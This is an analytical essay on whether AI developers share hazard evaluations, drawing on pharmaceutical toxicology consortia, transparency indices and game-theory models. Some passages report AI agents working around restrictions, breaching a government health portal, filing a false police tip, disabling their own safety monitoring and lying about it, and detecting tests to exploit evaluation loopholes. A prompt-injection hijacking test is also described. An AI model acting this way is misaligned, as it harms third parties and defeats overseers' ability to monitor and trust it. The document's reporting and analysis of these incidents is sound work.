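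The FDA, the University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International founded the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit, in 2005. The following year, C-Path announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Eight drug companies joined at the start, including GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Novartis and Pfizer, and the FDA advised the consortium without becoming a member. The companies agreed to share their methods in detail, and each would try another's to see whether it gave the same results. C-Path would summarise the comparisons for the FDA, which would base its guidelines on the methods that proved reliable. Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* reports that members could patent methods they developed through the consortium but had to give other members access to them.

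The consortium's first major result concerned kidney damage. Researchers usually looked for it by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen in the blood, but these often miss the early stages, as Blank, De Felice and colleagues explain in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (2009), the FDA's assessment of the consortium's evidence. The consortium considered 22 biomarkers, here meaning substances whose levels indicate injury. Many had too little data behind them, and it submitted seven to the regulators, all measurable in urine. One was kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), a protein that the kidney produces when damaged.

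The evidence came from studies in rats. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) reports 19 studies from Novartis, 20 from Merck and four from the FDA's own laboratories. For up to about three weeks, researchers gave the rats either a substance known to damage kidneys or, in some studies, one known not to. Pathologists then examined the kidneys under a microscope and graded any damage. Merck and Novartis used an agreed vocabulary and a common scale from 0 to 5, so "moderate" damage meant roughly the same at both companies.

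The companies then measured how well each biomarker separated injured rats from uninjured ones, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen injured animal has a more abnormal reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. For damage to the kidney's tubules in the Novartis studies, creatinine scored 0.72, urea nitrogen 0.75 and KIM-1 0.89. For damage to the kidney's filters, creatinine scored 0.55, compared with 0.90 for cystatin C, another of the new biomarkers.

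The companies checked one another's work less than the original plan suggested. Merck, Novartis and the FDA all measured KIM-1, but the data for each of the other six biomarkers came from a single company. The three sites had only two kidney toxins in common, cisplatin and gentamicin. Blank and colleagues questioned whether the pathologists graded the damage without knowing which treatment a rat had received. The European Medicines Agency noted that the pathologists had examined only one section of one kidney, and that the companies had often collected the data retrospectively.

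Both regulators accepted the seven biomarkers anyway, for a narrow purpose. FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008) is an April letter to the project's leaders, who worked for Novartis, Merck and C-Path. The European agency's committee adopted its conclusions the same month and published the final version in January 2009. Companies could choose to add the biomarkers to the standard tests in rat studies as further evidence of sudden kidney damage. The regulators would consider the biomarkers' use in human trials case by case, and did not qualify them for general monitoring of patients.

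The consortium grew to more than 200 scientists, by C-Path's count, from organisations that included the sixteen largest drug companies. Members eventually shared data from over 90 animal studies and more than ten human ones. In 2018 the FDA qualified a combined measure of six urine biomarkers for early human trials, based on evidence from the consortium and a second group. Any drug developer, including those that contributed nothing, can now use that measure for its approved purpose without resubmitting the evidence. The members therefore can't have been relying on exclusive access to make the work worthwhile. Regulatory acceptance was valuable to each of them and would have been hard to get alone.

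Drug companies have also cooperated on other hazards. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an account of an organisation that runs joint safety research, describes a programme to find out which laboratory tests predict a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The results supported an international testing guideline, which the account credits with largely eliminating unexpected cases caused by approved drugs, although other changes in drug development may have contributed.

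### How drug companies pooled confidential studies

Companies can agree on a test method more easily than they can hand over years of results. BioCentury's *Share and share alike* (2001) said companies were unlikely to pool all their toxicology data, because knowledge of useful chemical structures was too valuable, and would probably keep their fastest screening technology to themselves. It suggested that developing new tests together and sharing the structures of drugs that had already failed were more promising.

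Nine years later, thirteen companies began the eTOX project with academic groups and smaller firms. The thirteen companies' archives held thousands of reports on animal studies that other companies had never seen, mostly on paper or as scanned files. The European Union and the drug industry backed the work through a partnership, the Innovative Medicines Initiative. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports total funding of €18.7 million.

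The companies didn't send their reports directly to one another. They chose Lhasa Limited, a British charity with experience of handling confidential chemical data, as an "honest broker" that would hold the database and control access to it. Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe how a study reached the database. The company's own staff first had to clear the report for release. The company or a contractor then extracted the data and sent it to Lhasa Limited, which checked it and added it under one of four levels of protection:

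- Public data, which outsiders could have on request.
- Non-confidential data, which all project members could see, including the chemical structure.
- Confidential data, for which members could see the toxic effects but not the structure or what the drug was for. The broker held the missing details, and researchers building predictive models could see them only under a secrecy agreement.
- Private data, which stayed inside the company, though the company could use it to check the project's predictive models.

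By the end of 2012, almost three years into the project, only half of the companies had contributed their first reports, and the database covered 160 substances. By August 2014 it covered 1,403, of which 37% were confidential. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*, give the final count as 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds. They attribute this growth partly to legal agreements, software that ran behind each company's firewall, outside pressure to share data, and trust that grew as the companies worked together. Companies also became more willing to contribute when they saw others doing so.

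Members could then look up whether a chemical similar to their new drug had harmed an animal's liver or kidneys in someone else's study. The information had competitive value too. One company found that more than 15% of the compounds in the database came from other companies' work on the same biological target as its own drug. Members could also compare their drugs with competitors' without running new animal studies. The companies apparently accepted revealing some competitive information in exchange for better predictions.

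The companies still held back a good deal. A quarter of the compounds in the final database had no chemical structure, and more than half had no stated target. Briggs and colleagues note that even data on a failed drug could be sensitive, since the company might still be interested in related compounds. Companies also disagreed about whether data on drugs already on the market was sensitive. According to Lab News' *Big data for understanding small molecules*, one participant got general permission for full or restricted sharing, depending on whether a compound was on the market, abandoned or still in development.

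A successor project, eTRANSAFE, ran from 2017 to 2023 and collected results for individual animals, where eTOX had collected group averages. It also added some data from human trials. *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that about halfway through the project, companies had classified 91% of the data they had donated as impossible to share within it. The data was in the broker's database, but other members couldn't see it. Legal barriers were the main difficulty.

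In response, the project proposed partial sharing, in which a company would release everything measured in the animals but withhold the drug's structure, names and codes, target and intended use, and the company's own name. Lhasa Limited (2022) surveyed the participating companies and found substantial agreement that these were the sensitive details while a substance was still of strategic interest. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *eTRANSAFE* that by the end of the project, companies had shared almost 10,000 studies that were available nowhere else. They think such projects are more feasible in drug safety because drug companies don't mainly compete on it.

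The free-rider problem in the earlier calculation also appeared in practice. *eTRANSAFE* (Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a company's risk grows with the amount of data it contributes, so each does best by contributing as little as possible. It recommends a legal agreement with senior management that covers many contributions, so that staff don't have to seek approval for each one. It also recommends that the broker be neutral, secure and already known to the members, and that companies keep ownership of what they contribute. These measures make contributing easier and less risky, but they don't require any company to contribute its fair share.

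### How far the comparison with toxicology holds

Drug companies had several advantages that AI developers may lack, most obviously patents. A company can reveal the toxic effects of a patented drug without allowing rivals to sell it. AI developers depend more on secrecy, and a rival that learns a good elicitation technique can often start using it immediately. The difference is smaller for evaluation results, because a rival that learns a model's score on a biological test still doesn't have the model. Control over the model therefore protects the developer much as a patent would. Even with patents, drug companies weren't comfortable sharing everything, as the missing structures in eTOX show.

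Drug companies had also already paid for the data. Before a drug's first human trial, regulatory guidance calls for toxicity tests in two mammalian species, one of them a rodent. Companies therefore had archives of broadly similar studies, and the extra cost of sharing them came mainly from legal clearance, extraction and cleaning. Even so, the eTOX team had to match 105,000 descriptions of findings to 7,300 standard terms. AI developers design many of their own hazard evaluations, and legal duties to run them are recent and uneven, so pooled AI results would probably be harder to compare than the animal studies were. Developers who made their tests comparable would also get no reward as clear as the FDA's acceptance of a biomarker.

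The closest AI equivalents of failed drugs are retired models and tests that have become too easy. Their commercial value disappears quickly because developers replace models much faster than drug companies replace drugs. This should make old evaluation data easier to release, but it also makes the data less useful. An old report on liver damage in rats can still help predict the effects of a similar new compound, because rat biology hasn't changed, but a 2024 model's failure at a hacking task is weak evidence of what a model can do in late 2026. Old results might be more useful for checking whether a test worked, for example by comparing a model's scores with the misuse that investigators later found.

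Drug companies also had a stronger commercial reason to want accurate tests than AI developers do. According to Nature Biotechnology, at least a third of all compounds that enter development are lost because of organ damage, so a company that detects it sooner can stop spending money on a drug that won't sell. But an AI model with a high hazard score may be an excellent product, and the score mostly brings its developer extra costs. In the sum above, a shared test may therefore be worth less than 5 to a developer unless it cares a lot about preventing a disaster or expects to suffer from one.

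AI tests can also become less useful as more people use them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Test items can also end up in training data. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Each additional developer that receives a set of test items could therefore make the set less useful for everyone. In drug toxicology, rats can't tell that they are in a kidney study, and publishing a biomarker doesn't make the next drug's effects harder to detect. The kidney biomarkers became more credible as more companies used them.

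Timing is another difficulty. The consortium needed two years to get its first biomarkers accepted for rat studies, and twelve years to get a panel accepted for human trials. Some outside testers of AI models now have days to study a model before its release, according to Axios. If joint validation took two years, the models a test was designed for would probably be out of use by the time the test was approved.

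The most important difference from drug toxicology is probably that a hazard score can also measure capability. Liver damage in a rat is usually a poor guide to how well a drug treats disease, so a company can often disclose one without the other. A test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws measures programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for. The overlap varies between hazards. Scores on a biological weapons test partly reflect general scientific ability, but the market for that ability is smaller than the market for programming skill. A test of whether a filter blocks dangerous requests reveals little about how capable the model is. The same is true of a test of whether the model tries to deceive its users, unless the tasks are very difficult.

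### Separating the method from the model's capability

Defenders of sharing can reply that developers can help one another without exchanging capability results. In eTRANSAFE's partial sharing, companies shared measurements but withheld the drug's identity. AI developers would instead need to keep the scores private and share the threat models, grading methods and statistics needed to interpret them.

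Threat models, marking guides and rates of agreement between human graders are easy to share because they reveal little about any particular AI model. A developer whose chemistry experts give the same answers very different marks could learn a lot from how a rival trained its graders. Statistical practices are even easier to share, including how many times to repeat a test, how to count refusals, and how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Methods for detecting when a model has recognised that it is being tested may be especially valuable, because every developer's results are less trustworthy without them.

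Toxicology suggests that developers could also share data from control groups. Animals in a control group don't receive the drug, so their results reveal almost nothing about it. eTRANSAFE built a prototype that reuses data from control animals in old studies, in the hope of replacing some of the animals in new ones. Uplift studies also have control groups, whose members work without the model, so their scores reveal nothing about the model's capabilities.

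Pooling these scores could make small studies more precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between two groups is σ√(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the group sizes. With ten people in each group, this is 0.45σ. If six developers pooled ten control participants each, each developer could compare its ten model users with all 60 controls, cutting the standard error by about a quarter, to 0.34σ. The developers would need to use the same task, the same marking guide and similar participants, and to update the controls as ordinary internet resources improved. They would also need to share only the scores, because the participants' written plans might be dangerous.

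A harder problem is that describing a method doesn't prove it works. Regulators accepted the kidney biomarkers because companies supplied results as well as instructions. But the consortium could get many of those results without revealing anything about its members' secret drugs, by using substances such as cisplatin and gentamicin, whose effects on the kidney were already well known. AI developers could similarly run one another's tests on older models, or on models that anyone can download. If two developers got different scores for the same public model, they would learn that their methods differed without revealing anything about their newest systems.

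This would leave some uncertainty about the newest models, much as rat studies leave uncertainty about people. A test that works on an older model may fail on one that is better at recognising tests or exploiting loopholes. Developers would also have to decide whether to share their elicitation techniques. Two developers could use the same threat model, tasks and marking guide and get different scores because one was better at drawing out its model's abilities. Comparing results on a public model would reveal the gap, but to close it, the better developer would have to explain a technique that might also improve its rival's products.

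## Whether reputation makes developers publish hazard results

A developer that gains little from sharing with rivals might still publish hazard results to protect its reputation. Customers can buy from someone else, investors can sell their shares, and journalists and critics can draw attention to a missing safety report. If these groups heavily penalized developers for not publishing, most developers would publish promptly, and those under the closest scrutiny would publish the most. Counts of company disclosures only partly fit this prediction.

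### What the counts of disclosure show

The most thorough count covers transparency in general, including hazard evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into a company's main model, 30 concern the model and its evaluations, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores.

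The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Much of the drop from 2024 may come from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter. All 14 companies in the 2024 index had volunteered reports on their own practices, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

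The drop in volunteers from 14 to seven is probably better evidence of a decline, since it doesn't depend on the scoring. Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and one company said its team was too busy. If a poor score did serious damage, companies would presumably make time to take part.

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated its risks before release and reported the results at release. These risks include more than large-scale hazards, so even fewer companies may have reported hazard evaluations on time. The table shows how many indicators some of the companies satisfied.

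| Company | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IBM | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI did better on risks than on capabilities, partly because the capability indicators also cover information that few companies disclose, such as the code and prompts needed to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. But frontier developers differ widely. Google, Meta and xAI published much less about risk than Anthropic and OpenAI, even though they compete for many of the same customers and are covered by the same newspapers. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much a company cares about it, and that market pressure neither forces nor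 prevents it.

Companies disclosed less about their methods than about their results. Only IBM released the code and prompts for a risk evaluation, and no company did so for its tests of safeguards. Only three published any evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since the prompts for a biological weapons test might be dangerous. But firms' written descriptions of their tests also vary in detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers have published, test by test. For cyberattacks, one entry lists eight challenges covering four skills, with the testing set-up and baseline scores, while another mentions threat modelling and building challenges in general terms.

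IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM is a poor guide to frontier developers. It estimates that one of its Granite models cost a total of $10 million, very little by frontier standards, so the model probably has fewer dangerous abilities to report and fewer secrets worth copying.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, reputation would give a company a reason to improve its score only until it is no worse than its peers.

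### What a direct request can draw out

Companies reveal more when someone asks them directly and publicly scores their answers. In 2024, the companies in the index each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the average score rose by almost ten points after companies saw their initial scores and clarified or corrected their disclosures. Some of that increase may have come from companies pointing researchers to documents that were already public.

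This process mainly drew out information other than hazard results. The new information in 2024 mostly concerned the workers who produce training data, the computing power used in training, and the rules for users. In 2025 the index prompted some companies to describe how they protect their models from theft. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, disclosed enough to satisfy the indicator on theft protection. That indicator requires only a description of the measures, and publishing one does a company much less harm than publishing a list of ways around its safeguards.

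In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

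The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places on the White House indicators, although five of them were only average in the transparency index. The results probably differ because many of the White House indicators concern safety work, which frontier developers do a lot of and readily describe. By contrast, a third of the marks in the index are for information about data, computing power and other resources, which those developers are most secretive about. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored at most three out of 34 on that part.

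One of the White House indicators is whether a company shares information with other companies. Wang and colleagues counted only public documents, so a company that shared a lot with its rivals in confidence would score zero if it never said so publicly. The score therefore reflects companies' public statements about sharing more than the sharing itself. The commitments also included no way to monitor compliance, which may have weakened the incentive to keep the less visible ones.

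### Chinese developers

Chinese developers publish results much less often. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Reuters reported in October 2026. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, nine of which had the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

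The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look more secretive than they are about their strongest models. It gives a small or specialised model from 2021, when few developers published hazard results, the same weight as a 2026 flagship. The transparency index, by contrast, covered one main model per company. But only 1.1% of the releases had results by launch, so ordinary customers were probably not demanding them.

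Companies may also have run tests they didn't publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and has repeated its tests since. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. A developer whose most important audience is the government may have good reason to participate in such tests and little reason to publish its own. This could be changing. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as secondary.

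Outsiders can sometimes publish results a developer leaves out. Z.ai, one of the nine companies, reported no results on agent security for its GLM-5.2 model, so CAISI ran its own test and published the results. The test measured how often an attacker could hijack an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents, and reported how often the best of them succeeded. Tests like this reduce what a developer gains by not reporting results, but they come after release and can't cover models the developer keeps to itself.

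### Two late safety reports in 2025

Twice in 2025, a well-known developer released a leading model without a safety report, attracted criticism, and later published one. These episodes give a better view than averages, which can't show whether pressure works on a particular company.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. When journalists asked why, Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model, and Google had promised both the White House and the Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that the card contained little detail, especially about dangerous capabilities, and Google published more at the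 end of the month. The complaint from 60 British lawmakers, which Nolan reported, came in August, after Google had published the information. Wan and colleagues didn't count Google among the companies that reported risk results on release.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Some of the strongest criticism came from safety researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic both condemned the launch in public, Marks calling it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This removed one possible excuse for silence, since outsiders now knew that results existed. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, with results from tests that included biology and cybersecurity.

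Both companies published more promptly afterwards. Google published a card and a separate report on severe risks at about the time it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 close to their releases. Public pressure probably helped, but it isn't the only explanation. Both companies had agreed to follow safety rules in the European Union's code of practice before they released these later models, and xAI signed up three weeks before it published the Grok 4 card.

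Criticism in these cases did more to get a document published than to make it thorough. Journalists can easily see that a card is missing, and a company can fix this in days if it has already run the tests. It takes an expert to notice that a card includes too little about elicitation, and the public is much less interested in that story. Neither company seems to have lost many customers by being late. The main consequence was embarrassment, and a company willing to put up with a few weeks of it could launch first and publish later.

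### Incidents that developers reported in 2026

By 2026 developers were also publishing accounts of what their AI agents had done wrong. OpenAI had described 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

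These reports suggest that firms don't always hide bad news. They show that tests can cause harm, they could lead to restrictions, and they can't have helped sales much. But some of the incidents might have become public anyway because they affected other organisations. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system can't count on keeping the break-in secret, and will usually look better if it discloses it first.

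Authorities sometimes learned of incidents months later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked the tip as spam. Detecting and reporting this took two months, a delay the police called unacceptable.

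Anthropic may not have known for part of that time what its model had done, so a delay like this doesn't prove that a company was hiding something. A company that monitored its agents better would have more incidents to report and get more bad press, so one that monitored them poorly might look safer. If readers count incidents without considering how hard the developer searched for them, reputation could discourage developers from looking for problems.

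Fear of exposure doesn't explain every report. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these cases. OpenAI may have wanted other developers to check for the same problem, or hoped that a record of candour would make its other statements more believable. It was also publishing incidents regularly by then, and people would have noticed if it had suddenly stopped.

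### Capability figures that developers chose to publish

The clearest exception to the withholding view came a month later, when OpenAI published pretraining figures that it had good commercial reasons to keep secret. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers track how well their models predict text and use the results in shared safety standards.

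The measure works as follows. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a passage that the model hasn't seen, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

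OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but would take about one year at the later rate.

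Rivals can learn a good deal from this. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training, and pretraining began to matter again only in 2026. Knowing that would help a competitor decide how to divide its computing power. OpenAI's chart even included an unreleased internal model. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

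Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that developers rarely share this kind of data and publishes Anthropic's own curve "in kind". Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also describes three drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, after pretraining.

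Public pressure may have affected when Anthropic published its figures. When OpenAI published, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. On 30 November thezvi called on Google to publish its figures, and on Anthropic to either publish its own or explain why the measure was poor. Anthropic did both four days later. It could have been planning to do this anyway, since the twelve days after OpenAI's publication were not long to prepare such a release.

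The two companies therefore revealed how quickly their most advanced models were improving, even though no customer had demanded this information. Under a strict version of the withholding view, they would never have done so. Reciprocity seems to have mattered as well as reputation, because Anthropic's disclosure responded to a rival's, and both companies wanted to influence how the industry might limit itself.

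The figures measure general capability and give no direct information about biological weapons, cyberattacks or deception. OpenAI also didn't publish the code on which it tested the models, so a rival can't run the same test. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so it is hard to tell from the two curves who is ahead. The results were also good news commercially, which the disclosure models predict firms will publish. A steep improvement may worry the public, but to investors, customers and job applicants it is a sign that the company is doing well. A developer whose progress had stalled would have had much less reason to publish similar figures.

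Anthropic had been much more protective a month earlier. It gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

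Anthropic had already voluntarily published related summary figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. But it withheld the detail that outsiders would need to judge those figures. As with the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, what is disclosed seems to depend on how useful the information would be to someone else.

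METR's agreement with Anthropic does make reputation more effective, because it let METR say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. Outsiders therefore know that evidence exists, who withheld it and why, which they usually don't know when a firm stays silent. They still can't tell whether the withheld evidence was alarming, since evidence that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research would be both a warning sign and a valuable trade secret.

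### Who rewards a developer for publishing

Developers have a strong reason to publish high hazard scores when customers want the skill being tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, alongside results in mathematics and computer use. Customers pay for security skills, so this score helps sell the model, whereas a high score on a biological weapons test would not.

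Business customers may reward openness in general. The three highest-scoring companies in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask questions before signing a contract. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39. And business customers have little reason to ask about catastrophic risk.

Investors' reactions are harder to assess because a high hazard score can bring a developer extra costs but may also show that the model is unusually capable, which makes the company worth more. An investor who owns shares in only one developer might prefer that it not publish its hazard results. One who owns shares in several would lose from a disaster at any of them, and so should want them all to share better tests. Wan and colleagues note that investors already rely on published evaluations, but mainly to judge which models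 are most useful.

Members of the public could first buy shares in Anthropic when it floated in November 2026. A prospectus has to describe the material risks of an investment, but a company can warn that its models might be misused without giving any test results. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic an unsafe company. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares still rose 17% on their first day. This suggests that expert criticism won't necessarily make it harder for a developer to raise money. It is only weak evidence that investors ignore safety, because the statement was mostly about Anthropic's decision to race towards self-improving AI and revealed no new hazard results.

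A developer's own staff may be a more demanding audience than customers and investors. Employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, according to a caption accompanying Thorbecke's column. Some of these employees, unlike outsiders, have seen the results, so the company can't reassure them with a vague summary. They are also expensive to replace. But many own shares and would lose money if disclosure helped a rival, so they might not press for results to go to the public as well as to management.

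## What rival developers have shared with one another

A developer can also exchange findings privately with a rival. This avoids most of the bad press, and the rival's findings may be more valuable to the firm than public goodwill. But no customers or journalists police such an exchange, so it lasts only while both firms think they benefit from it.

### How long an exchange can last

Suppose two developers swap findings every three months, each giving the other one finding, such as a newly discovered way past a model's safeguards. Each firm gains b from the finding it receives and loses c, which is less than b, by giving away its own. If they expected to swap only once, each would do best to take the other's finding and give nothing, so neither would share. Repeated swaps can work if each firm shares for as long as the other does and stops for good once the other holds back. Let d, between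 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with the current one.

1. A firm that always shares gets b − c in every round. The total is (b − c)(1 + d + d² + …), which equals (b − c)/(1 − d).
2. A firm that holds back gets b now and nothing afterwards.
3. Sharing is at least as good as holding back when (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b.
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives b − c ≥ b − bd, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b.

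If b is 5 and c is 2, sharing can last once it has begun, as long as d is at least 0.4. A wait of three months hardly matters to a large company, so d depends mostly on the chance that there will be a next round. If there is a 30% chance each quarter that the exchange ends for some unrelated reason, d can't be higher than 0.7. Even when d is high enough, two firms that expect nothing from each other have no reason to start sharing, and may need an outside body to bring them together.

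Sharing also depends on each firm noticing when the other withholds a finding. A firm that withholds one saves c, but with probability q the other firm finds out and ends the exchange, which would have been worth (b − c)/(1 − d) from the next round onwards. Sharing is then worthwhile when q × d × (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ c, or d ≥ c/[c + q(b − c)]. With the same figures, the minimum d is 0.4 if the other firm always notices, 0.57 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. Detection is probably poor among AI developers because, as in Dye's model, a silent firm may have nothing to report.

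A growing technical lead makes the exchange less attractive to the firm in front. Let g be the size of the lead, where 0 means the firms are level. Suppose the leader's benefit falls to b(1 − g), because it has already solved many of the problems the follower reports, and its loss from sharing rises to c(1 + g), because its findings are further ahead of what the follower knows. The follower's benefit rises and its loss falls. If b is 5, c is 2 and the firms always notice withholding, the minimum values of d are as follows.

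| Lead (g) | Leader shares if d is at least | Follower shares if d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | Never shares | 0.13 |

If d is 0.8, the leader stops sharing once its lead passes one third, which is when the follower most wants to continue. In the table, each lead is permanent. If the firms expect the lead to keep growing, the leader will stop earlier because later rounds are worth less to it. If both firms knew which round would be the last, neither would have a reason to share in that round. They would then have no reason to share in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

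A leading developer may still stay in an exchange because an accident at a rival would harm it too. The benefit of receiving information also shrinks faster for some kinds than for others. A follower's capability tests are of little use for assessing a much stronger model, but a follower with many users may well be the first to see a new attack. Exchanges of attack warnings should therefore outlast exchanges of capability results.

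### Two economic models of sharing security data

Economists studied a similar problem after the US government began in the late 1990s to encourage companies to share computer security data through industry centres. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that sharing lowers the cost of reaching any given level of security. But each firm then has a reason to spend less on its own security and rely on what the others learn. Without further incentive, firms also break their promises to share, and the group underinvests.

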